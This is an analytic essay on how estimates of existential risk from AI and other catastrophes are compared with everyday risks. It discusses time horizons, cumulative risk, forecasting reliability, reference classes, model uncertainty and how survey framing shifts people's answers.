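
The choice of horizon matters far more than this correction. For illustration, the middle row of the table below assumes that a quarter of men his age die of other causes by 73, roughly what British life tables show, and that the risk from AI has reached 5% by then.

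| Horizon | Death from AI | Death from other causes | AI's share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years (to age 53) | 3.7% | 5.3% | 41% |
| 50 years (to age 73) | 5% | 25% | 17% |
| Whole life | At most 7.9% | At least 92.1% | At most 7.9% |

If both risks were constant from year to year, AI's share would be the same over any horizon. It falls over longer horizons because ordinary death rates rise steeply with age, while the post treats AI as a one-time danger when AGI arrives. The author chose thirty years, a period in which a young man's risk of dying from other causes is low.

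nostalgebraist's more important objection was that this makes the 41% useless as a guide to what to worry about. Dying young is unlikely, even on the author's assumptions. People who do die young mostly die of things that kill the young, so their deaths are unusually likely to involve a bus and unusually unlikely to involve Alzheimer's disease. It doesn't follow that a young person should care more about buses than about Alzheimer's. According to nostalgebraist, the calculation would suit someone who placed a constant value on being alive until 2052 and no value on being alive afterwards.

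The author replied that dying young is worse than dying old. If he avoids dying of Alzheimer's, something else will kill him soon afterwards, but if he avoids being killed by a bus today, he probably has another sixty years. He conceded that the statistic gave him no selfish reason to work on AI safety, since one person can do so little about the risk. He had wanted an "emotionally visceral" way to show that the danger is real for people alive today.

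He could have made that point without conditioning on an early death, by counting the years of life he loses to each risk on average. A 3.7% chance of dying at about forty, when he would otherwise have lived another forty years, is an average loss of about a year and a half. A 10% chance of dying of Alzheimer's five years before something else would have killed him is an average loss of half a year. So a young man could reasonably worry more about AI than about a disease that is more likely to kill him. The 41% doesn't show this, because it leaves out every death after 53.

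The author listed several other weaknesses. He thought the estimates of AI risk were plausibly much too high, because people who publish them tend to be those who already take the risk seriously. But he had also used the same 7.9% regardless of when AGI arrived, and he expected the risk to be substantially higher if it came soon, since there would be less time to make it safe. He had also ignored future progress in medicine. His own guess was a 25% risk from AGI, with even odds of AGI by 2040. That implies at least a 12.5% chance of death from AI by 2052, and a share of at least 70%. Other readers disputed whether a guess about AI belongs on the same chart as counted deaths, which is a separate question from whether the two cover the same period, people and outcome.

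Cotra's timeline is out of date. It gave AGI a less than even chance of arriving by 2052, and many forecasters now expect it much sooner. If AGI is almost certain within thirty years and is as dangerous as the post assumed in 2022, the post's estimate of the chance of dying from AI rises from 3.7% to nearly 7.9%, and AI's share of deaths rises to about 60%.

### The risk this century and the risk over all centuries

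The choice of horizon matters even more for humanity, which might last much longer than any person. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) distinguishes *period risk*, the chance of a catastrophe in each period, such as a century, from *cumulative risk*, the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the period risk stays constant, the compounding formula gives the cumulative risk.

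Each row of this table expresses the same risk in three ways, assuming it stays constant. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1% a year to allow for the possibility of extinction.

| Estimate | Per year | Per decade | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, for the twentieth century | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| Ord, for this century | 0.18% | 1.8% | 17% |
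| Hubinger's lower bound | 1% | 10% | 65% |

The 0.1% a year is also the basis for a 2016 claim, repeated by BioEdge, that a person's risk of dying in a car crash is less than a fifth of their risk of dying because humanity goes extinct. Hubinger's 10% is smaller than Ord's one in six, but it covers a decade rather than a century, so it implies a yearly risk almost six times as high. The 65% extends Hubinger's ten-year rate over a whole century, though Hubinger said nothing about the later decades.

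Thorstad mainly criticizes an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom supposes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. If each lives for a hundred years, that makes 10^16 future lives. He concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives (10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8).

For this to work, the reduction has to be in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, and it has to be *absolute*, meaning that it is subtracted from the risk. A 20% absolute reduction takes a risk from 30% to 10%, while a 20% *relative* reduction takes a risk from 10% to 8%.

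Thorstad objects that even such a small reduction in cumulative risk requires an enormous fall in the risk per century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so if the risk per century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 - r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10^-8, r has to be below about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) Ord's estimate of one in six is roughly ninety thousand times higher. Thorstad adds that people alive today may be able to reduce the risk in this century or the next few, but can probably do much less about the risk a million centuries from now.

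In the comments on the forum version of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord agreed that lasting a billion years requires a very low risk, and that considering period risk is a useful check. But he argued that Bostrom's estimate passes this check, because it requires only a small chance that humanity will reach such a low risk anyway. The action Bostrom is evaluating doesn't have to bring it about. Ord suggested that a one-in-a-million chance would be enough, and thought the real chance was much higher. He pointed out that the nautilus, a relative of the squid, has survived for about 500 million years, so some forms of life do face risks that low.

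Ord's reply is persuasive. Suppose that humanity, if it survives this century, has a one in a million chance of becoming safe enough to last a billion years. Then reducing this century's risk by one percentage point raises the chance of lasting that long by 0.01 × 0.000001, or 10^-8, which matches the size of the risk reduction in Bostrom's example. But the calculation also shows why Thorstad finds the example misleading. Taking a percentage point off the risk of catastrophe this century would be a great achievement, yet it sounds like almost nothing when expressed as a millionth of a percentage point added to the chance of lasting a billion years.

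Such tiny chances of survival depend on the risk staying constant, which is doubtful. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to Thorstad, applies the Stern Review's 0.1% a year to longer periods. At that rate, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but only a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. The essay describes the first figure as plausible but the other two as much too low.

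One reason it gives is that the yearly rate is uncertain. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has suggested that Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 37%. Someone who found the two rates equally credible should therefore put the chance at about 18%, the average of 37% and the near-zero chance at Stern's rate.

The essay also distinguishes risks that last as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, from *transition risks*, which come with a particular change. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity survives its arrival, the danger may not return every century. According to the essay, some danger could still remain unless a benign AI gained a permanent advantage over its rivals.

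This affects which everyday risk makes a good comparison. The risk from driving accumulates for as long as someone keeps driving, so a year of driving carries about a tenth of the risk of ten years, and a lifetime of driving is a reasonable comparison for the risk of nuclear war over the same years. A transition risk is more like the risk of dying during an operation. If a surgeon gives a patient a 5% chance of dying in surgery, that figure covers the whole operation, and dividing it by the patient's remaining years wouldn't show how likely he is to survive it.

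## Counted frequencies and judged probabilities

Two probabilities can cover the same period, people and outcome even though one comes from a count and the other from someone's judgement. Readers may not notice which is which. In 2016 several publications compared a count of road deaths with an extinction risk that its author had assumed for the sake of a calculation, without judging how likely extinction was.

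### How an assumption became an estimate

The Stern Review used its assumed 0.1% yearly chance of extinction to weigh costs today against benefits in the distant future. Economists usually give welfare less weight the later it comes. Nicholas Stern, who led the review, thought it wrong to count people for less merely because they will be born later, but he accepted that they might never be born. He therefore reduced the weight of future welfare by 0.1% a year, so welfare a hundred years from now counts for about 90% as much as welfare today. At 2% a year, it would count for about 13%.

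Guessing too high was fairly safe for this purpose. A higher chance of extinction gives future generations less weight, which weakens the case Stern was making for spending on the climate now. But in a comparison with car crashes, guessing too high exaggerates the conclusion.

The comparison came from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Global Priorities Project in Oxford. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman, describes how the meaning of the number changed. Sandman points out that the report first said the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% chance, which was true in a sense. A summary on its own page then called the number an "estimate" and added that, if the number was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in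 a car crash. On 29 April 2016, Robinson Meyer built an article in The Atlantic around that sentence.

The number kept changing as other people repeated it. In *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, HughPickens.com presented it as the risk from climate change or an accidental nuclear war. In the Fortune article *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, Geier (2016) wrote that the Stern Review "believe" there is a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Geier also converted a lifetime crash risk of 1 in 120 into 1.2% instead of 0.8%.

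A critic on Tumblr then pointed out that Stern had never offered the 0.1% as an estimate. *The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016) quotes the critic as writing that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had helped produce the report, "seems very confused re: the future of humanity". The Global Priorities Project conceded the point, published an erratum with a link to the criticism, and got The Atlantic to correct its article. Sandman noticed that The Atlantic's correction gave the assumption as a ".01 chance", which is ten times too high. In July, IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, was still comparing Stern's number with the odds of a fatal crash.

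Even the "five times" is puzzling. Meyer put an American's yearly chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 9,395, or about 0.011%, and 0.1% is more than nine times that. Sandman took the lower ratio as a sign of caution. More likely, the Oxford comparison was with the risk to a typical person anywhere in the world. About 1.25 million people out of 7.3 billion were dying on the roads each year, or 0.017%, and 0.1% is 5.8 times that.

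The correction doesn't show that 0.1% was too high. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, left out Stern's number because it "was not actually meant as an estimate". Aird converted eight others to yearly rates, and their median is 0.19%, almost twice Stern's assumption. These estimates come mostly from people who study catastrophes, and they cover a mixture of outcomes, but using them in the comparison would give a more alarming answer than the one the Oxford authors had to correct.

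Sandman gives another example of the same mistake. In 2004 a health economist at the CDC, the US public health agency, put some assumptions about a fairly mild flu pandemic into a computer program, which calculated 2 to 7.4 million deaths. Journalists reported this as the CDC's prediction of deaths from bird flu. A reader who sees only the number can't tell whether it came from counting, judgement or assumption.

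### Whether they can be compared at all

Stern's number was a poor choice because nobody believed it. Ord does believe his estimate of one in six, at least roughly, so using it in a comparison raises the harder question of whether a sincere judgement can be compared with a counted frequency.

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) review 67 published claims about existential hazards and explain that people use "probability" to mean two different things. Frequentists mean how often something happens when the same conditions recur many times, while Bayesians mean a degree of belief, which new evidence should change according to a fixed rule. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the probability of extinction can only be Bayesian.

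A credence has a size, although ScienceAlert suggests that Bayesian probabilities are a kind of ranking, whose exact values we shouldn't take directly. If that were right, Leigh could say that a catastrophe is likelier than a fatal crash, but not that it is fifteen times as likely. A choice between risks can show how large a credence is. Suppose a machine will roll a die once this century and kill everyone if it lands on six. Someone can either dismantle the machine or remove every other risk of extinction this century. If she has no preference, she considers the other risks as likely as rolling a six. If she would rather dismantle the machine, she considers them less likely. Either way, she has compared a credence with a frequency that anyone could check by rolling dice.

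The case for allowing such comparisons goes like this:

1. When someone has to choose between reducing two risks of the same harm, what matters about each probability is its size.
2. A base rate describes the past. To use it in a choice about the future, someone has to judge that the future will be similar, and the result of that judgement is a credence.
3. A credence based on poor evidence may be too high or too low. Anyone who has reason to think it errs in one direction should adjust it until that reason is gone.
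4. So a credence about extinction and a credence about car crashes are the same kind of thing, and it makes sense to divide one by the other.

The case against starts from what a reader can check:

1. A base rate comes from a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases, and other people can inspect the cases. Extinction has no such group.
2. When people can't inspect the reasoning behind a forecast, they can still look at the forecaster's record. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.
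3. Readers trust numbers because most of the ones they meet come from counting or measurement. A guess that appears beside a count borrows some of that trust.
4. So a writer who puts the two side by side misleads readers about how much is known.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about what a person can do with her own beliefs and the second is about what she can expect other people to accept. Someone who doesn't share Ord's belief learns from Leigh's comparison only what follows from that belief.

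One reader objected to the young man's calculation that AI would account for 41% of his chance of dying within thirty years. The reader said that the figures for ordinary deaths were "a forecast based on counting", while the AI figures were an attempt to predict something that had never happened. The young man replied that the life tables were less solid than they looked, because they projected today's British death rates thirty years ahead, which assumes no great advances in medicine, no much worse pandemic and no major war. He agreed that the AI figures were shakier, but thought this was a difference of degree.

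He was right that both numbers involve a judgement about the future, but the degree matters. Another reader proposed allowing for a tenfold error in the AI figure in each direction, and thought even that was far too small for something so speculative. If the 3.7% chance of death from AI is ten times too high, AI's share of early deaths is

0.37 / (0.37 + 5.3) = about 6%

and if it is ten times too low, the share is

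37 / (37 + 5.3) = about 87%

The reader concluded that the young man was not justified in calling AI his most likely reason to die young. The 41% makes the young man's claim look more robust than it is. AI is sure to come first only if its own figure is above 1.3%, the most that any other single cause accounts for. The claim would still hold if the right figure for AI were half of 3.7%, but might not if it were a third.

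If someone gives a probability of 5%, with a range from 0.5% to 50%, the range can be read as how far new information might move their estimate. Philosophers call this the *resilience* of a credence. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another is known to be biased, but nobody knows which way. The credence in heads on the first toss is one half for both. After ten heads in a row, it is still one half for the fair coin but much higher for the biased one. The coins are equally good for a bet on a single toss, but paying to see more tosses before betting can help only with the biased coin.

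The tenfold range also casts doubt on the original 3.7%. If the young man considered 0.37%, 3.7% and 37% equally plausible, his credence should be their average, 13.7%. To stay at 3.7%, he would have to consider the lowest of the three ten times as plausible as the highest. So allowing for error can raise a small probability a great deal, even when the estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

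Ord warns that his figures are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". If his one in six could be wrong by a factor of about three either way, Leigh's figure of fifteen times as likely as a fatal car crash could be anything from five to fifty. Someone who accepts that range can still conclude that the catastrophe is likelier. Other estimates are harder to defend. Aird quotes Paul Christiano as saying of a 10% figure for AI in 2019, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." Christiano added that he would give different numbers if asked again.

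### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments using forecasts of extinction from AI to justify policy, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could reasonably be expected to accept. If it forbids companies to release AI models openly, for example, it has to explain to the people this harms why the danger is great enough to justify the ban, and citing an expert's estimate of 10% doesn't explain that.

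Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to point to similar past cases, as an insurer does. The insurer's choice of reference class might change a driver's estimated risk by about 20%, which is tolerable. Finding a reference class is harder for political events. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, argues that a Greek exit could still be classed with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

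She can also deduce the probability from a theory. This works reasonably well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI, whose risks depend on how the technology progresses and how people govern it.

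Otherwise she can only ask the sceptic to trust her judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, with a quarter at 12% or more and a quarter at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter gave practically zero. They disagreed this much even though they had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

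A good record could justify trusting one forecaster over another, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show who is right about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it. The other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts we would need from each to be 95% sure of seeing in their scores that the first is better. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, we would need about a hundred million. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, we would need about a trillion.

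These totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and their luck on ordinary events hides the small difference on rare ones. If they answered the same questions, as people in forecasting tournaments usually do, most of the luck would cancel out. About a hundred thousand questions would then be enough with either score, and only the thousand or so about events rarer than 1% would affect the comparison. A cruder test needs fewer questions. If 500 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. A forecaster who gave each of them 1% and saw none happen was therefore either very unlucky or set her probabilities too high.

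So people can detect inflated forecasts of rare events if they have enough forecasts to check. But to check forecasts of extinction from AI this way, they would need hundreds of events similar enough for a forecaster's record on them to be relevant. The difficulty of finding such events is the reference class problem again, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion better than the figure of a trillion forecasts does.

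They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting, and in some circles a high p(doom) is a sign of commitment. Averaging many estimates wouldn't help if most of the forecasters shared the same bias. Similarly, Aird says that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates before giving their own.

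Narayanan and Kapoor give another, weaker reason for suspicion. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so they think it's rational for an uncertain forecaster to report the high end of her range. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average of her range. Reporting the average isn't exaggeration, even when it's far above the median (13.7% compared with 3.7%, for example), because the average is the right number to use in a decision.

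Two years later, Shendruk repeated much of this argument in response to Hubinger's 10%, which she called "a hunch with a percent sign". She contrasted it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on more than a hundred years of safety data. She wrote that combining many experts' baseless estimates only produces another baseless number, and that repeating the 2022 tournament today would only produce more recent hunches.

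This goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor do. They say they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, but they object that these particular probabilities are unreliable. Estimating the risk of a plane crash also takes judgment, because someone has to decide which years, airlines and aircraft to include. Flying in 1930 was far more dangerous than it is now, so most of those hundred years are useless for estimating the risk of a flight tomorrow. Reasonable choices give roughly similar answers for planes but wildly different ones for AI.

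The best short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor came from a reader, who said that the uncertainty applies to their own claims too. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but how do they know if nobody can estimate the risk? They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

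Narayanan and Kapoor argue, roughly, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. But that principle is about when governments may use force, and it doesn't make the risk smaller. A government that waits for a well-founded number before acting is still betting that the danger is small enough to wait. Their argument gives officials a good reason not to cite 10% as though it were a finding, but it doesn't give a person a good reason to act as if she thought the probability were zero, and they never claim that it does.

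Another reader pointed out that it is unclear what people giving these numbers assume about efforts to prevent a disaster. For asteroids, we can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect one, and then estimate how much deflection would help. For AI there is no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. Beard and colleagues assume that people will go on reducing each risk about as much as they do now, though they suspect this makes the risks look larger than they will be. The rate of road deaths also depends on precautions such as seat belts, speed limits and drink-driving laws, and it would be a poor guide to the danger of driving without them. But we know which precautions were in force when those deaths occurred, whereas someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% may be assuming a great deal of safety work or none.

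### Choosing the reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the proposed reference classes for AI in a few sentences. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) discusses them at much greater length. To find a *prior*, a probability to start from before considering arguments specific to AI, he collected several groups of past events to which the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong. His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted those groups.

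Here are the results for five of the classes, over fifty years. The averages give more weight to the cases he considered more informative.

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | Chance of human extinction from each | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
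| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everyone | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is over a thousand times the lowest, though both come from historical data. Someone who thinks of AGI as a new and cleverer species will start from about 7%, and someone who classes it with asteroids and supernovas will start from about 1 in 19,000.

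Even within one class, the method matters. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so a simple count gives a rate of zero, which would mean that no invention ever could. Freitas-Groff avoids this with a standard statistical device. After n harmless inventions, his formula puts the chance that the next one causes extinction at

0.5 / (n + 1)

He applied it both to broad categories of threatening inventions and to individual ones. The formula gives 6.3% for 7 categories and 0.6% for 81 separate inventions, which match the ends of his range. So the estimate changes tenfold depending on whether, say, all nuclear weapons count as one invention or several. Surviving seven categories is also weak evidence of safety. Even if each had carried a 48% chance of killing everyone, there would still have been about a 1% chance of surviving all seven.

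Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it and the dispute is never settled. Freitas-Groff thinks the objection is fair but doesn't defeat the method, since some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise shows what someone has to believe to reach a very high or very low estimate. He concludes that the classes give a reason for concern that doesn't depend on speculation, though most of them don't support a better than even chance of doom. They also suggest that AGI is much more likely to take over a large share of humanity's resources than to kill everyone, with averages of about 16% to 26% for the share it would control.

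That is a reasonable use of the numbers, but it doesn't cleanly separate counting from judging. Freitas-Groff counted real things, such as extinct species and recalled cars, then had to judge how closely each resembles AGI. Using car crash rates takes the same kind of judgement, since an Australian who uses the American rate will overestimate her risk. But she will be off by a factor of about two, while someone who picks the wrong reference class for AGI may be off by a factor of a thousand.

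Catastrophes in general pose a similar problem, because the closer an event comes to extinction, the fewer examples there are to count. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. Sandman knows of only two events, both pandemics, that killed a tenth of it. Since no event has killed everyone, estimating the probability of extinction from these counts requires assuming a mathematical relationship between how bad disasters are and how often they happen, and different assumptions give very different answers.

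People can disagree just as much when they use the same assumptions. Beard and colleagues describe two teams that estimated the risk that laboratory research on dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both teams took the chance that a worker becomes infected and multiplied it by the chance that the infection escapes and spreads, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

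Humanity's long survival does limit how high some risks can plausibly be. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 0.1% chance of wiping us out every year, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.999^200,000, or about one in 10^87. Even at 1 in 14,000 a year, it would be less than one in a million. So if the true risk is anywhere near Stern's 0.1%, nearly all of it must come from things people have done recently, such as building nuclear weapons. This evidence is slightly suspect, because nobody would be here to observe it if humanity had died out. The limit is much looser for newer dangers. Even if nuclear weapons carried a 1% risk of extinction each year, humanity would have had about a 45% chance of surviving the past eighty years.

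### When the argument itself may be wrong

A forecaster with a good theory and a suitable reference class can still make a mistake. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release about as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million tons, because the physicists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. No margin of error within their calculation would have covered this, because the whole calculation was based on that assumption.

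Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show how to allow for such mistakes in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on risks that are very unlikely and very grave. Let X be the disaster, and let A be the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, which is the number calculated from the argument. P(X|not A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by how likely the argument is to be sound or flawed.

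Suppose that scientists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world, and that arguments like theirs are flawed one time in a thousand. The first term is 0.999 × one in a billion, which is almost exactly one in a billion. The second depends on how dangerous the experiment would be if the scientists had got it wrong:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Compared with the claimed risk |
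|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | The same |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | Twice as high |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 times as high |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times as high |

In the last two rows, the scientists' estimate of one in a billion has almost no effect on the overall risk. Even if a better calculation gave one in a trillion, the risk would barely change. To lower it, the scientists would have to make a flaw in their argument less likely, or find a second, independent argument that the experiment is safe even if the first one fails.

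Large estimates are much less sensitive to this *model uncertainty*, which can make a tiny probability thousands of times larger. Suppose the claimed risk is one in six, again with one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed. Even if the risk is zero when the argument is flawed, the overall risk only falls from 16.67% to 16.65%. In general, the overall risk is at least P(X|A)P(A). Someone who gives the argument for one in six only a 10% chance of being sound should still put the risk at 1.7% or more, about a tenth of the original estimate.

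Two estimates in Aird's database show the difference. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the next hundred years at about 1 in 30. James Fodor, in a critique of Ord's book, puts the chance of extinction from the same cause at 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000, and warns that nobody should take his estimates very seriously. If we ignore the difference between existential catastrophe and extinction, and each of them allows a 1% chance that the other is right, Ord's estimate falls from 3.33% to 3.30%, while Fodor's rises to 0.034%, about 170 times its original value.

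A risk can be negligible even if someone has miscalculated it. The chance that a new toaster will end the world is one example, because toasters in general have given us no reason to worry. P(X|not A) is a judgement, and someone who sets it at 10% for every new technology will conclude that they are all dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Nick Bostrom's remark that error in our assessments "often dominates in low-probability, high-consequence risks". They agree, but argue that no model can be used to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, or how large the risk is if it is, so a forecaster who takes Bostrom's advice ends up guessing even if she began with a good model.

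They are right, and the problem affects people who think the risk is tiny as much as people who think it is large. Fodor's 1 in 500,000 is about the chance of tossing nineteen heads in a row, a comparison that makes engineered pandemics sound like nothing to worry about. But anyone can check that a coin is fair by tossing it many times, and Fodor's estimate can't be checked that way. A reader who gives Ord even a 1% chance of being right should put the risk much higher, at about the chance of eleven heads in a row.

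## How familiar examples change the estimates people give

Familiar risks help people understand an estimate of extinction risk, but they can also change the estimate people give. The clearest evidence comes from two public surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament.

For the first survey, the Institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, and asked them about the same risks that its experts and superforecasters were considering. The graduates answered in percentages, and their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Institute's research director recalled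 wondering at first whether the experts had taught him anything that random people on the internet couldn't.

The Institute then surveyed the same people again with a different question. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then it asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe.

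| Outcome by 2100 | Public, as a percentage | Public, as "1 in X" after examples | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 0.38% | 3% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance to about 530. A government might make preventing extinction its main priority if it relied on the first survey, but would do better to work on everyday risks such as ladder falls if it relied on the second.

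The second answer, 1 in 15 million, may not be more accurate than the first, 5%. A species with a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction every 78 years would last more than a billion years on average, over twice as long as the nautilus has existed. Measured by ratio, the second answer is closer to the truth only if the true probability is below about 1 in 17,000. Even the superforecasters' median estimate is well over a hundred times that threshold.

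### What might explain the drop

One explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the 1 in 10 million in the newborn president example. The Institute tested this by asking the public again with the lowest probabilities removed from the list. According to Karger, several respondents chose the lowest probability they saw, whatever it was. He thinks they may have been badly calibrated, or may have been trying to say that the risk was very low. If they were trying to say that, they used the list more as a rating scale than as a set of facts to reason from.

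Answering in percentages could also have pushed the first answers up. One in 15 million is 0.0000067%, and few people would think to write that. Some questionnaires don't allow answers that small. In a study of medicines published in January 2026, *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, participants read about side effects with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01% but could answer only in whole percentages. Someone who believed the 0.01% figure had to answer either 0% or at least 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

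But awkward decimals can't be the whole explanation. When the Institute asked its public sample for the chance of extinction from AI by 2030, also as a percentage, the median was 0.001%, so at least half of them were able to give a very small percentage.

Some people may have misunderstood the second format, in which a larger number means a smaller risk, and typed a large X because they were alarmed. If most people had made this mistake, though, they would probably have given a larger X for extinction from any cause than for extinction from AI, which they considered less likely. They gave a smaller one instead. The coin and lightning examples on the list also showed them how the format works.

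The most plausible explanation is that most respondents had no settled probability to report. Karger suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalls a podcast on which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI will cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, but when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. That is five times the median estimate of the tournament's AI experts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that many people think extinction is "possible, but extremely unlikely", and express this with very different numbers depending on how they are asked.

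If so, neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is what the public believes. The respondents' relative judgements were much steadier. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. A ratio of medians isn't the same as the ratio a typical person would give, but it suggests that people had some idea of how AI compares with other dangers, even though they had almost no idea what probabilities to give.

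### What the surveys can't separate

The Institute added the examples and changed the answer format at the same time, so the surveys can't show which of the two caused the drop. To find out, it would need results for all four combinations:

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer as a percentage** | 5% | Unknown |
| **Answer as "1 in X"** | Unknown | 1 in 15 million |

A third difference is that everyone had already answered the percentage question when they saw the examples. Being asked again may have made some of them think their first answer was wrong, and the list of rare events was a strong hint about which way to change it.

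Readers of the announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One expected the format to matter even with few examples, because people usually see odds used for very unlikely things, such as winning the lottery, and percentages for things like elections. Another thought the long list of rare events was the more likely cause, and proposed two experiments. The first would keep the rare events but write them as percentages, so that lightning becomes 0.0003%. The second would keep the "1 in X" format but use common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples were responsible, people would give tiny estimates in the first experiment and large ones in the second.

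*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) reports three earlier experiments of a similar kind on ordinary hazards. Participants estimated the likelihood of various dangers on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and some also saw other risks for comparison. The choice of scale strongly affected the size of the estimates. Showing comparison risks did not weaken this effect, but it did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while estimates for more common events changed relatively little.

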